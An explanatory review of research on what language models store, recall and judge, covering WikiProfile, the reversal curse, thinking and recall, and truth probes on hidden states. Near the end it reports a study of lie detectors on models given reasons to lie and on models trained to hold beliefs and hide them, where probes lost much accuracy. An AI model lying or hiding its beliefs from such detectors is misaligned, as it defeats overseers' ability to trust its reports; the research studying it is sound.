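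The researchers looked for the multi-verse state in these models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of songs. They asked the models whether a song held a certain rank in a certain week, testing songs that had held the same rank in nearby weeks and, for comparison, other songs from the top ten. The models were worse at rejecting the songs from nearby weeks, especially those from the week before or after.

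This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts. A song's rank in a given week never changes, so no fact has gone out of date. An imprecise memory for dates would also produce confusion between neighbouring weeks. Gemini 3 Flash confused the week in question with earlier and later weeks about equally often, which suggests imprecise memory. GPT-5.4 confused it more often with earlier weeks, which fits the persistence of old answers better.

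Knowing a subject well can lead a model to accept incorrect statements about it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice altered definitions, and found 69 that every model accepted, most of them with a part missing. One described a standby element that activates when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure must be in the primary element. A model that knows the term can fill in the missing words from memory and not notice that they are missing. In some cases, a model mentioned the problem in its written reasoning but accepted the definition anyway.

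### Agreeing with one's own mistakes

Developers increasingly build systems in which a model reviews its own work, such as a program it has just written. Such a review is likely to miss self-consistent errors, because the same misconception can affect both the work and the review.

Models tend to rate their own work too highly. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems, and judge the answers. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly, while its verdicts on another model's answers were 65% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own answers in particular, OpenAI's models overrated one another's, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated everyone's. An elaborate procedure in which o3 checked each answer several times removed most of this bias.

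Accuracy is a poor measure of how good judges are on such hard questions. In the main comparison of judging methods, the reported figures imply that only 65 of the 500 answers were right, so rejecting every answer would have scored 87%. The most accurate method scored 85.4%. It had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because 40% of the answers it approved (16 of 40) were right, compared with 13% of all the answers. But it missed the other 49 right answers.

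*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, June 2026) tested whether self-consistent models are more reliable. The study used 12 kinds of test and 491 concepts on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then had to answer it. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example of something and listed its attributes, then answered that the example did not have all of them.

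The researchers compared these scores with physician-confirmed mistakes by medical AI. Models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on medical exam questions. The estimated coefficient was 1.116, which means that moving from chance-level to perfect agreement would multiply the odds of reproducing a mistake by about three (*e*^1.116). A more realistic difference of 0.2 would raise the odds by about 25%.

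This result comes from comparing ten models, which may differ in many other ways. Within a single model, mistakes were not detectably more common on the concepts it handled more consistently. The link weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig removed one of the 12 tests, in which a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorses it. Many of the medical mistakes were omissions, such as advice that left out a warning sign, so that test may measure tolerance of incomplete answers more than consistency. The study counted how often models made known mistakes, not how often they caught them on review. It gives good reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, but it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe.

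### Training the generator to follow the validator

If a model judges answers better than it produces them, its judgments could help train it to answer. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) presents such a method. The researchers first had to define agreement between a model's judgments and its answers for questions with several right answers. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a good judge accepts both. But a model asked for an example will say "helium" far more often because the word is more common, and that isn't a mistake.

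Their solution is to ask for a wrong answer as well. A common word tends to be more likely in both cases, so comparing the two probabilities should cancel out the effect of frequency:

corrected score = ln P(answer | request for a right answer) − ln P(answer | request for a wrong answer)

With invented probabilities, the correction works like this:

| Answer | Asked for a noble gas | Asked for something else | Corrected score |
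|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3.7 |
| Oganesson | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 3.7 |
| Hydrogen | 0.02 | 0.30 | −2.7 |

The raw probabilities rank hydrogen, a wrong answer, above oganesson. The corrected scores are equal for the two noble gases and much lower for hydrogen.

The formula comes from a model of an ideal speaker who never gives an answer they believe is wrong, unless asked to. The probability that this speaker gives an answer is the probability that they believe it is right, multiplied by the probability that they choose it from the answers they believe are right. When the speaker is asked for a wrong answer, the probability is calculated the same way from the answers they believe are wrong. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds that the speaker believes the answer is right, multiplied by the ratio of the two choice probabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues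 assume that this ratio is about 1 and acknowledge that they can't measure it. If the ratio is the same for every answer to a question, it doesn't affect training, which uses only the order of the scores.

Part of the apparent gap disappeared before any training. On a test of following instructions, Gemma 2 9B's raw probabilities ranked a right response above a wrong one only 57.5% of the time, little better than guessing. A simpler correction, which subtracts how likely the response is without the question, raised this to 81%. The model's probabilities evidently contained much more information about which responses were right than the raw rankings showed.

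The training then adjusts the model so that its corrected scores rank pairs of answers to the same question as its own judgments do. It also uses some answers with known labels. On the instruction task, the training raised the correlation between Gemma's scores and its judgments from 0.36 to 0.63. On programming problems, the correlation for Gemma 4 31B rose from 0.22 to 0.76, and the model's accuracy as a judge did not fall. On naming members of categories, an earlier method that ignores word frequency did about as well.

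These gains are in how a model ranks a fixed set of answers, including ones it would rarely produce. Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that its top-ranked answer, the one a user is most likely to see, became more accurate. The method also depends on a judge that is better than the generator. Any misconception in the model's judgments that no label corrects would pass into its answers, so its judgments and answers would agree on something false.

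## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model may fail to say where Oasis played their first gig because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but can't recall it. More training text might help with the first problem but do nothing for the second. In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish the two using only a model's answers, since the developers of the strongest models don't publish their weights or training data.

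### One success or four

The test of storage imitates the conditions in which a model probably learned the fact. The model receives the opening of a Wikipedia article, typically about 100 words, which stops just before the answer. In one version, the model completes the sentence. In the other, a question replaces the unfinished sentence, because a model trained as an assistant might continue the text in some other reasonable way. The model answers each prompt eight times without thinking, and passes if *g*, the share of gradable answers that are right, exceeds 0.5.

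The test of recall leaves out the article and asks four questions. Two are differently worded versions of the direct question, and two are versions of the reverse question. The definitions are:

encoded: *g* > 0.5 for at least one of the two article prompts (∃)

known: *g* > 0.5 for every one of the four questions (∀)

The symbols are the logical quantifiers "there exists" and "for all". Calderon and colleagues chose different quantifiers because, they argue, one reproduction is enough to show that the weights hold a fact, but a model that knows the fact should be able to give it however the question is phrased.

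Asking the four questions again with thinking switched on gives five possible profiles for a fact. The table shows invented scores out of eight that would place the Oasis fact in each profile.

| Profile | Better of the two article prompts | Worst of the four questions | Worst of the four, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Recall with thinking | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Recall failure | 8 | 1 | 3 |
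| Encoding failure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inference without encoding | 1 | 0 | 6 |

In the last row, the model may have inferred the venue from other facts, such as which Manchester clubs booked new bands, or it may have stored the fact in a way that the article prompts did not retrieve.

### Results from thirteen models

The researchers' benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts with ten prompts each: the two article prompts, the four questions, and a multiple-choice version of each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts and graded about 4.5 million answers from 13 models. Grades from a GPT-5-based grader matched Gemini's on 98.2% of a sample. The table gives percentages of all facts, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

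| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall only with thinking | Recall failure | Share of encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |

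The Gemini 3 models and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them, and even with thinking they failed to recall 11–12%. The last figure slightly understates the failures with thinking, because a fact counts as recalled if the model knew it either with or without thinking, and thinking sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 on every measure. The study doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026.

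Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger mainly improves encoding and doesn't necessarily improve recall. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures rose from 13% of all facts for the smallest model to 32% for the largest. But a model can only fail to recall a fact it has encoded, and the larger models had encoded more facts. The share of encoded facts that were recalled directly rose from 6% to 47%, which suggests that size improved both encoding and recall.

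### How much of the gap follows from the definitions

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any prompt, whether it contains an article or a bare question, and that the results are independent. The two definitions then give:

encoded: 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known: 0.9⁴ = 66%

Questions are no harder than articles for this imaginary model, yet its two scores differ by 33 points, about the same gap as GPT-5's. Real failures aren't independent, since a model that fails to recall a fact under one wording is likely to fail under another, so the definitions alone probably create a gap smaller than 33 points. The recall failures are still real, because the model gets a question wrong about a fact it can reproduce elsewhere. But the size of the gap doesn't show that the original context is much better than a question at prompting recall.

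GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. It passed all four for about 65%, so it failed only direct questions for roughly 9% of the encoded facts, only reverse questions for 18%, and both kinds for 8%. About half of its apparent recall failures would therefore not count as failures if knowing a fact only required answering the direct questions.

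The same arithmetic affects the finding about rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of five percentage points. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have stored most rare facts but often fail to recall them.

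If results were independent across prompts, pass rates of 95.9% and 89.2% on each prompt would produce those recall figures, along with encoding scores of 99.8% and 98.8%. A difference of under seven points on every kind of prompt can thus appear as one point in encoding and 21 points in recall. Rare facts are clearly harder for the model, but these figures don't establish that the difficulty lies mostly in recall.

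The wording of the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, which covered 13 models, with and without thinking, on four pairs of question types. Each test compared the number of facts on which a model passed under a wording close to Wikipedia's and under a more conversational one. The tests didn't measure whether these were the same facts. WikiProfile therefore shows that neither wording is harder on average, but individual answers may still depend on the wording, as BERT's did in the ParaRel test.

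The article prompts could also overstate what a model has stored, because the model might guess the fact from the text. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by selecting facts that the preceding text doesn't give away. One prompt describes the Scottish band Love and Money and stops before the name of its first bassist, Bobby Paterson. Given the same prompts, Gemma 3 1B reproduced only 14% of the facts, so most answers can't be obvious from the text. But a stronger model may be better at guessing. Testing it on articles about events after its training would show how often it can guess such facts correctly.

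The choice of facts is a more serious limit. They all come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to include in training and other websites often copy. The researchers also dropped any fact if a model using Google Search found more than one answer to one of its questions or needed clarification. This made the questions fairer but probably favoured well-documented facts. The high encoding rates therefore can't be assumed to hold for less-covered material, such as the old lottery results that Davidson and colleagues asked about.

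### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported the difficulty with reverse questions before WikiProfile. In *The Reversal Curse*, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 facts in each order and 30 paraphrases of each. One fact was that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. When the description came first in the training sentences, GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and zero in the other.

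Given a description, GPT-3 assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. If training had stored even a weak link in the reverse direction, the right name should have been at least somewhat more likely. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better, and neither did models that also saw other facts in both orders, which might have taught them that such statements can be reversed.

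In a second experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example. When given the parents it had identified, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had got right, so the 33% should be compared with 100% rather than 79%. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private people, but Llama-1 models without such training also identified parents much more often than children.

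Berglund and colleagues suggest that the failure comes from next-token prediction. Training on a sentence that goes from a description to a name teaches the model to predict the name from the description, but not the description from the name. Models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the failure doesn't come from an inability to reason about identity.

The effect of different training methods supports this explanation. Lv, Zhang and colleagues found in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) that GLM, whose training includes filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved models' performance on reversals by training them on text in both directions while keeping the words of each name in their normal order. They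 argue that even training on as much text as the internet contains doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rarely mentioned and may appear in only one order. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a remedy that changes only the training data and keeps ordinary next-token prediction.

Real facts often appear in both orders, which may be why GPT-5 still passed 74% of the reverse tests in WikiProfile. But 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. When they could choose from four options, nine did better on the reverse questions and four did about equally well on both. This is an instance of the generation–verification gap, and Calderon and colleagues conclude from it that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

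An earlier experiment by Lin, Fu and colleagues, reported in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), suggests another explanation. They trained chat models on Berglund's invented celebrities and added a multiple-choice test. The table gives LLaMA2-13B's results for naming a celebrity from a description.

| Order in the training sentences | Produces the name | Picks the name from four |
|---|---|---|
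| Name, then description | 2.2% | 70.3% |
| Description, then name | 91.0% | 27.8% |

In the second row, the model nearly always produced the right name without options, but did little better than chance when it had to choose the name from a list. Lin and colleagues found the reason by asking models to write down a relevant fact before choosing. The models usually started from one of the listed names and tried to recall its description, which they hadn't learned to do. Asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", LLaMA2-13B wrote that it was Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, and chose him.

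The same habit could explain the WikiProfile result. If a reverse question offers Oasis as an option, a model can recall the Boardwalk from Oasis and match it to the venue in the question. It can then recognise the right answer without any link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. Lin and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, so this remains a hypothesis about newer models, but the multiple-choice scores alone can't rule it out.

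Some evidence also suggests that models need to store the two directions separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden words, which largely overcame the reversal curse. On the celebrity facts, BERT-large answered 86.4% of the reverse questions correctly and Gemma 3 4B answered 45.0%. Both scores fell to zero when training never required the model to predict the entity that answers the reverse question.

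Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the networks' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two remained far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably distinguish such a pair from some pairs of different facts. This fits two separate entries better than one that works in both directions. However, the classifier could have missed a more complicated connection, and both models are small. If larger models store facts this way, some failures that WikiProfile attributes to recall are due to missing reverse entries. The benchmark would count these facts as encoded because its article prompts test only the forward direction.

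### What thinking adds

Thinking can help a model answer even a one-step question, such as one about a band's first gig. Models trained to think before answering recovered 40–65% of the WikiProfile facts that they had encoded but didn't know without thinking, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as evidence that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve stored facts. But part of the difference could arise because a model may have failed only one of the four questions about an encoded fact, which often leaves that fact closer to passing than one the model couldn't even reproduce in context.

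The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Thinking reduced Gemini 3 Pro's gap between popular and rare facts from 21 points to 12.5, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. A model that thinks first could answer a reverse question without having stored the reverse link, for example by listing Manchester bands and recalling where each first played.

Simply asking for reasoning is less effective. When prompted to reason step by step, the larger Gemma 3 models were more likely to give at least one right answer in eight, but less likely to give the right answer consistently. Even models trained to reason may not reason in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's scores by 1.1% and 1.3% on two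 sets of factual questions. The phrase did not improve these models' scores on mathematics problems.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined why thinking helps models with simple facts. They used models in which thinking can be switched on or off, and measured how often at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right. Thinking raised this rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, nearly doubling it in some cases. Questions that required several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, though the test contained few multi-step questions.

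One possible reason is that each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The table shows the model's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. The last two rows come from a separate analysis of many samples.

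| Text before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Own thinking, if it states facts and all are correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Repeating "Let me think." in thinking mode helped more than including it once, so switching the mode on can't explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of this filler and then declined. Filler provided most of the benefit of thinking when the model was scored on single answers. But over many attempts, real thinking did better than filler of any length, so the content of the thinking must matter too.

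What a model writes while thinking often consists of related facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers took such facts from the model's thinking, removed any that stated the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list with thinking off. It again named Birendra, but it gave the seventh king when meaningless text of similar length replaced the list. Across both sets of questions, the facts helped much more than the meaningless text.

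This is good evidence that related facts act as cues, but the lists may sometimes have included the answer itself. The researchers removed a statement only if it explicitly linked the answer to the question, so other statements could still name the answer. In those cases the model may have needed only to recognise the answer rather than recall it.

Related facts that the model invents can make its answers less accurate. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 samples of thinking per question. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of the samples whose facts were all correct and 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, so these differences exaggerate the harm.

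To adjust for difficulty, the researchers compared samples of thinking about the same question. They plotted the share of right answers after thinking with false facts against the share after thinking without them. If false facts made no difference, the fitted line should have a slope of about 1, but the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. These slopes suggest a smaller effect than the overall figures do, and even they may overstate it, because some shares come from as few as ten samples and random error in the shares without false facts also lowers the slope.

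Keeping only the thinking that stated facts, all of them correct, raised accuracy to the levels in the table's last row. This was a simulation that relied on a checker with web search. A system with such a checker could often look up the answer directly, so training models to recall correct facts would be more useful.

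## What hidden states reveal that answers do not

WikiProfile counts a fact as stored only if the model writes it in at least one setting. A fact that the model never writes could still leave a trace in its hidden states, which anyone with the model's weights can record and search. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property of a text, such as whether it is true, from the hidden states that the text produces.

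### How a probe works

In the procedure that Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) describe in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the researcher collects statements labelled true or false, gives each one to the language model, and saves the last word's hidden state from one of the later layers. The researcher uses the last word because information in these models flows only forwards. In "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk", the hidden state for "Oasis" can't reflect the venue, but the one for "Boardwalk" can reflect the whole sentence. The probe receives only the numbers in these hidden states, not the text.

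A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state **h** by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

p(true) = σ(**θ** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Training adjusts the weights **θ** and the offset *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses three. The weights **θ** are (2, −1, 1) and *b* is −0.1. If the Boardwalk sentence produces the hidden state (1.2, 0.3, −0.5), the total is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. If the same sentence with the Haçienda produces (−0.4, 0.6, 0.5), the total is −1.0 and the probability is 0.27. Geometrically, **θ** is a direction, and the probe measures how far along it each hidden state lies.

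The last step is to test the probe on a subject that was absent from its training. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, trained a small neural network as the probe on five subjects, and tested it on the sixth. In the same year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that hidden states for true and false statements have a linear structure, so a simpler, linear probe can also tell many of them apart.

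In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got similar results. A probe trained on hidden states from the middle layer of Llama 2-7B was right 83% of the time on average, ranging from 70% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. Prompting a language model to label the statements itself gave only 54%, as did training the same kind of probe on BERT's hidden states. Because the BERT probe used the same statements and labels, the higher score must come from something in Llama's hidden states that BERT's lack.

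### Searching without labels

People can only label statements whose truth they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided labels by using a rule of logic, that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the hidden state for each version.
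2. Subtract the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could separate the two versions by their last word.
3. Fit a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and choose its weights to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, which is also true of a useless probe that always outputs 0.5. The second term penalises that probe because the term is small only when at least one probability is close to zero. The first term is still needed to penalise a probe that always outputs zero.

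| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss, so CCS can sort answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy for whichever labelling worked better, so the score can't fall below 50%. The last two rows also show why the probe's output doesn't measure the model's confidence. The loss is always lower for 0.9 than for 0.6, even if the model is unsure.

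Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. On GPT-J, the only one of the five that generates text the way today's chatbots do, CCS reached 62%.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS did not lose accuracy, scoring 82.1% without the misleading questions and 83.8% with them. In this model at least, the hidden states still separated right answers from wrong ones when the output became less accurate.

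### Directions that resemble truth

A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with truth in its training statements. Levinstein and Herrmann checked for this by training probes on LLaMA 30B's hidden states for statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" and testing them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges cover three layers, with the best of ten probes for each.

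| Subject | Ordinary statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, after training on another subject's negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, so it would score about 18% on the scientific facts. The actual scores suggest that "not" affected the probes, but too little. Even the probes in the last column did poorly, although they were trained on the original versions of the test statements.

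Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe could detect instead of truth itself, such as being true and commonly believed, or being true and written in the style of Wikipedia. Researchers can rule out some of these by varying the training statements, but not all, because they need statements that people can label with certainty, and such statements tend to be widely accepted and easy to look up.

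CCS did no better on LLaMA 30B. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave ordinary statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, though about half of each group was true. It had evidently learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting each group's average hidden state should prevent this in a linear probe, because both groups then have the same average weighted sum. These probes had an extra layer, which can detect the remaining differences, but Levinstein and Herrmann found similar accuracy with other settings.

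Better normalisation may not be enough. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but that the next most prominent one may not be knowledge either. Logical rules can't distinguish "true" from "true and commonly believed", because both obey them. For either property, the probability that a statement has it and the probability that it lacks it add up to 1.

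*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, including two probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. When a prompt gave the models a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Both probes were much less accurate on 13 models trained to hold certain beliefs and hide them. A detector that read the models' written reasoning stayed at 82% accuracy, partly because the study had used that same reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

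### Right answers that a model doesn't produce

Many of these problems arise because the probe has to judge unrelated statements. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead compared possible answers to the same question. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact as:

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

*K* depends on how answers are scored. External scores use only the probabilities in the model's output. The study tried three: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe of the hidden states. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

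One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Producing it | Adjusted for length | Calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
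| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Only the probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones. But it gave none of the six a probability above 0.5, so a true-or-false test with that cutoff would have rejected them all. *K* measures whether the order is right, so a perfect score doesn't require high confidence.

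The full study covered about 1,700 questions and three models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions asked for spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Such questions usually have one clear answer, which is hard to guess. For each question, the researchers took the model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples, and added the reference answer if it was missing. Another language model graded the answers.

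The probe gave a higher *K* than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external score always came from asking the model whether an answer was correct, which is another case of models judging facts better than they produce them.

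For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. Yet in 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above all the wrong ones, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where no other correct wording had appeared and the reference answer's probability was below 1%. These results are unlikely to be luck, because the questions about spouses produced over 200 different wrong answers each on average, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

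The form of the answers is harder to rule out. In the probe's training examples, each right answer matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The probe may therefore have learned partly to favour names in their standard form, which the added reference answers also have. A good control would add reference answers borrowed from other questions, which are wrong but equally well formed, and measure how often the probe ranks one of them first.

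The size of the gap also depends on which external scores are tested. The definition covers every possible external score, but the researchers tried only three. None of these was trained for the task, whereas the probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions. Better prompts might narrow the gap, since asking a model directly can work well. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025 that models asked whether their own statements were truthful scored 0.82 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The best lie-detection method in that study scored 0.88.

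Hidden knowledge was of limited practical use in Inside-Out. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to choose from 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the reference answers missing from the samples. Much of the possible gain therefore could not be achieved by choosing among the samples alone, because the models almost never produced the right answer to some questions. They might still have produced some of these answers in a different context, as they did for many facts in WikiProfile when given the article prompts.

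### Testing a model's own statements

Azaria and Mitchell's false statements included "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a model would be unlikely to write. A probe could recognise such statements by how improbable they are. To test this, Servedio and colleagues replaced them with false statements that the model found about as probable as the true ones. They also dropped facts that the model seemed not to know. The probe's accuracy on Llama 2-7B's middle layer fell from 83% to 74%, or to 77% when its training also used the new statements. Improbability therefore explains only part of the original result.

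The decline was much greater for statements the models had generated themselves. The researchers asked Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B each quiz question ten times, used GPT-4o mini to mark the answers, and kept, for each model, the questions it answered correctly about half the time. They trained the probes on questions from 13 of 14 quiz websites and tested them on the remaining one. The probes' accuracy averaged 55–59%, depending on the model and layer, and results were similar on two other question sets.

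This selection produced an even mix of right and wrong answers, but it also removed the facts the models had learned best. If a model gives the right answer five times in ten, it may be guessing between two names, and its hidden states may contain nothing that separates them. The low scores are good evidence that these probes can't detect such errors, but they may understate how well probes work on facts a model has learned well.

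Servedio and colleagues also used a stricter test than Inside-Out. They applied a single cutoff to separate true answers from false ones across many questions, whereas Inside-Out compared answers within each question. The Volvo example passes the within-question test but fails with a cutoff of 0.5. The two results are therefore compatible, since hidden states can help choose among possible answers even when they don't provide a dependable test of whether a single statement is true.

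Probes can also pick up certainty instead of truth. A model's right answers mostly concern facts it knows, unlike its wrong ones, so a probe trained on both may learn only whether the model knows the subject. Inside-Out reduced this risk by training on questions for which the model's most likely answer was right, and pairing that answer with a wrong one to the same question. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) instead uses a probe with more than two classes, which avoids forcing every statement into "true" or "false", and combines it with conformal prediction, a statistical method for expressing how uncertain a prediction is.

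### Information a model has and information it uses

A probe might also extract information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts stock prices perfectly by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong about the market. The uncle doesn't believe the reversed forecasts or act on them.

Several controls can show that the information comes from the hidden states and not from the probe's training. A linear probe can do little computation. Comparing two models, as with Llama and BERT, keeps the training statements the same. Inside-Out removed test questions from the training set and, for marriages, ensured that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question. Halving the training set made little difference, so the probe was probably not memorising facts. But these controls don't show whether the model uses the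 information. The uncle's forecasts would pass similar tests because they contain information about prices. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

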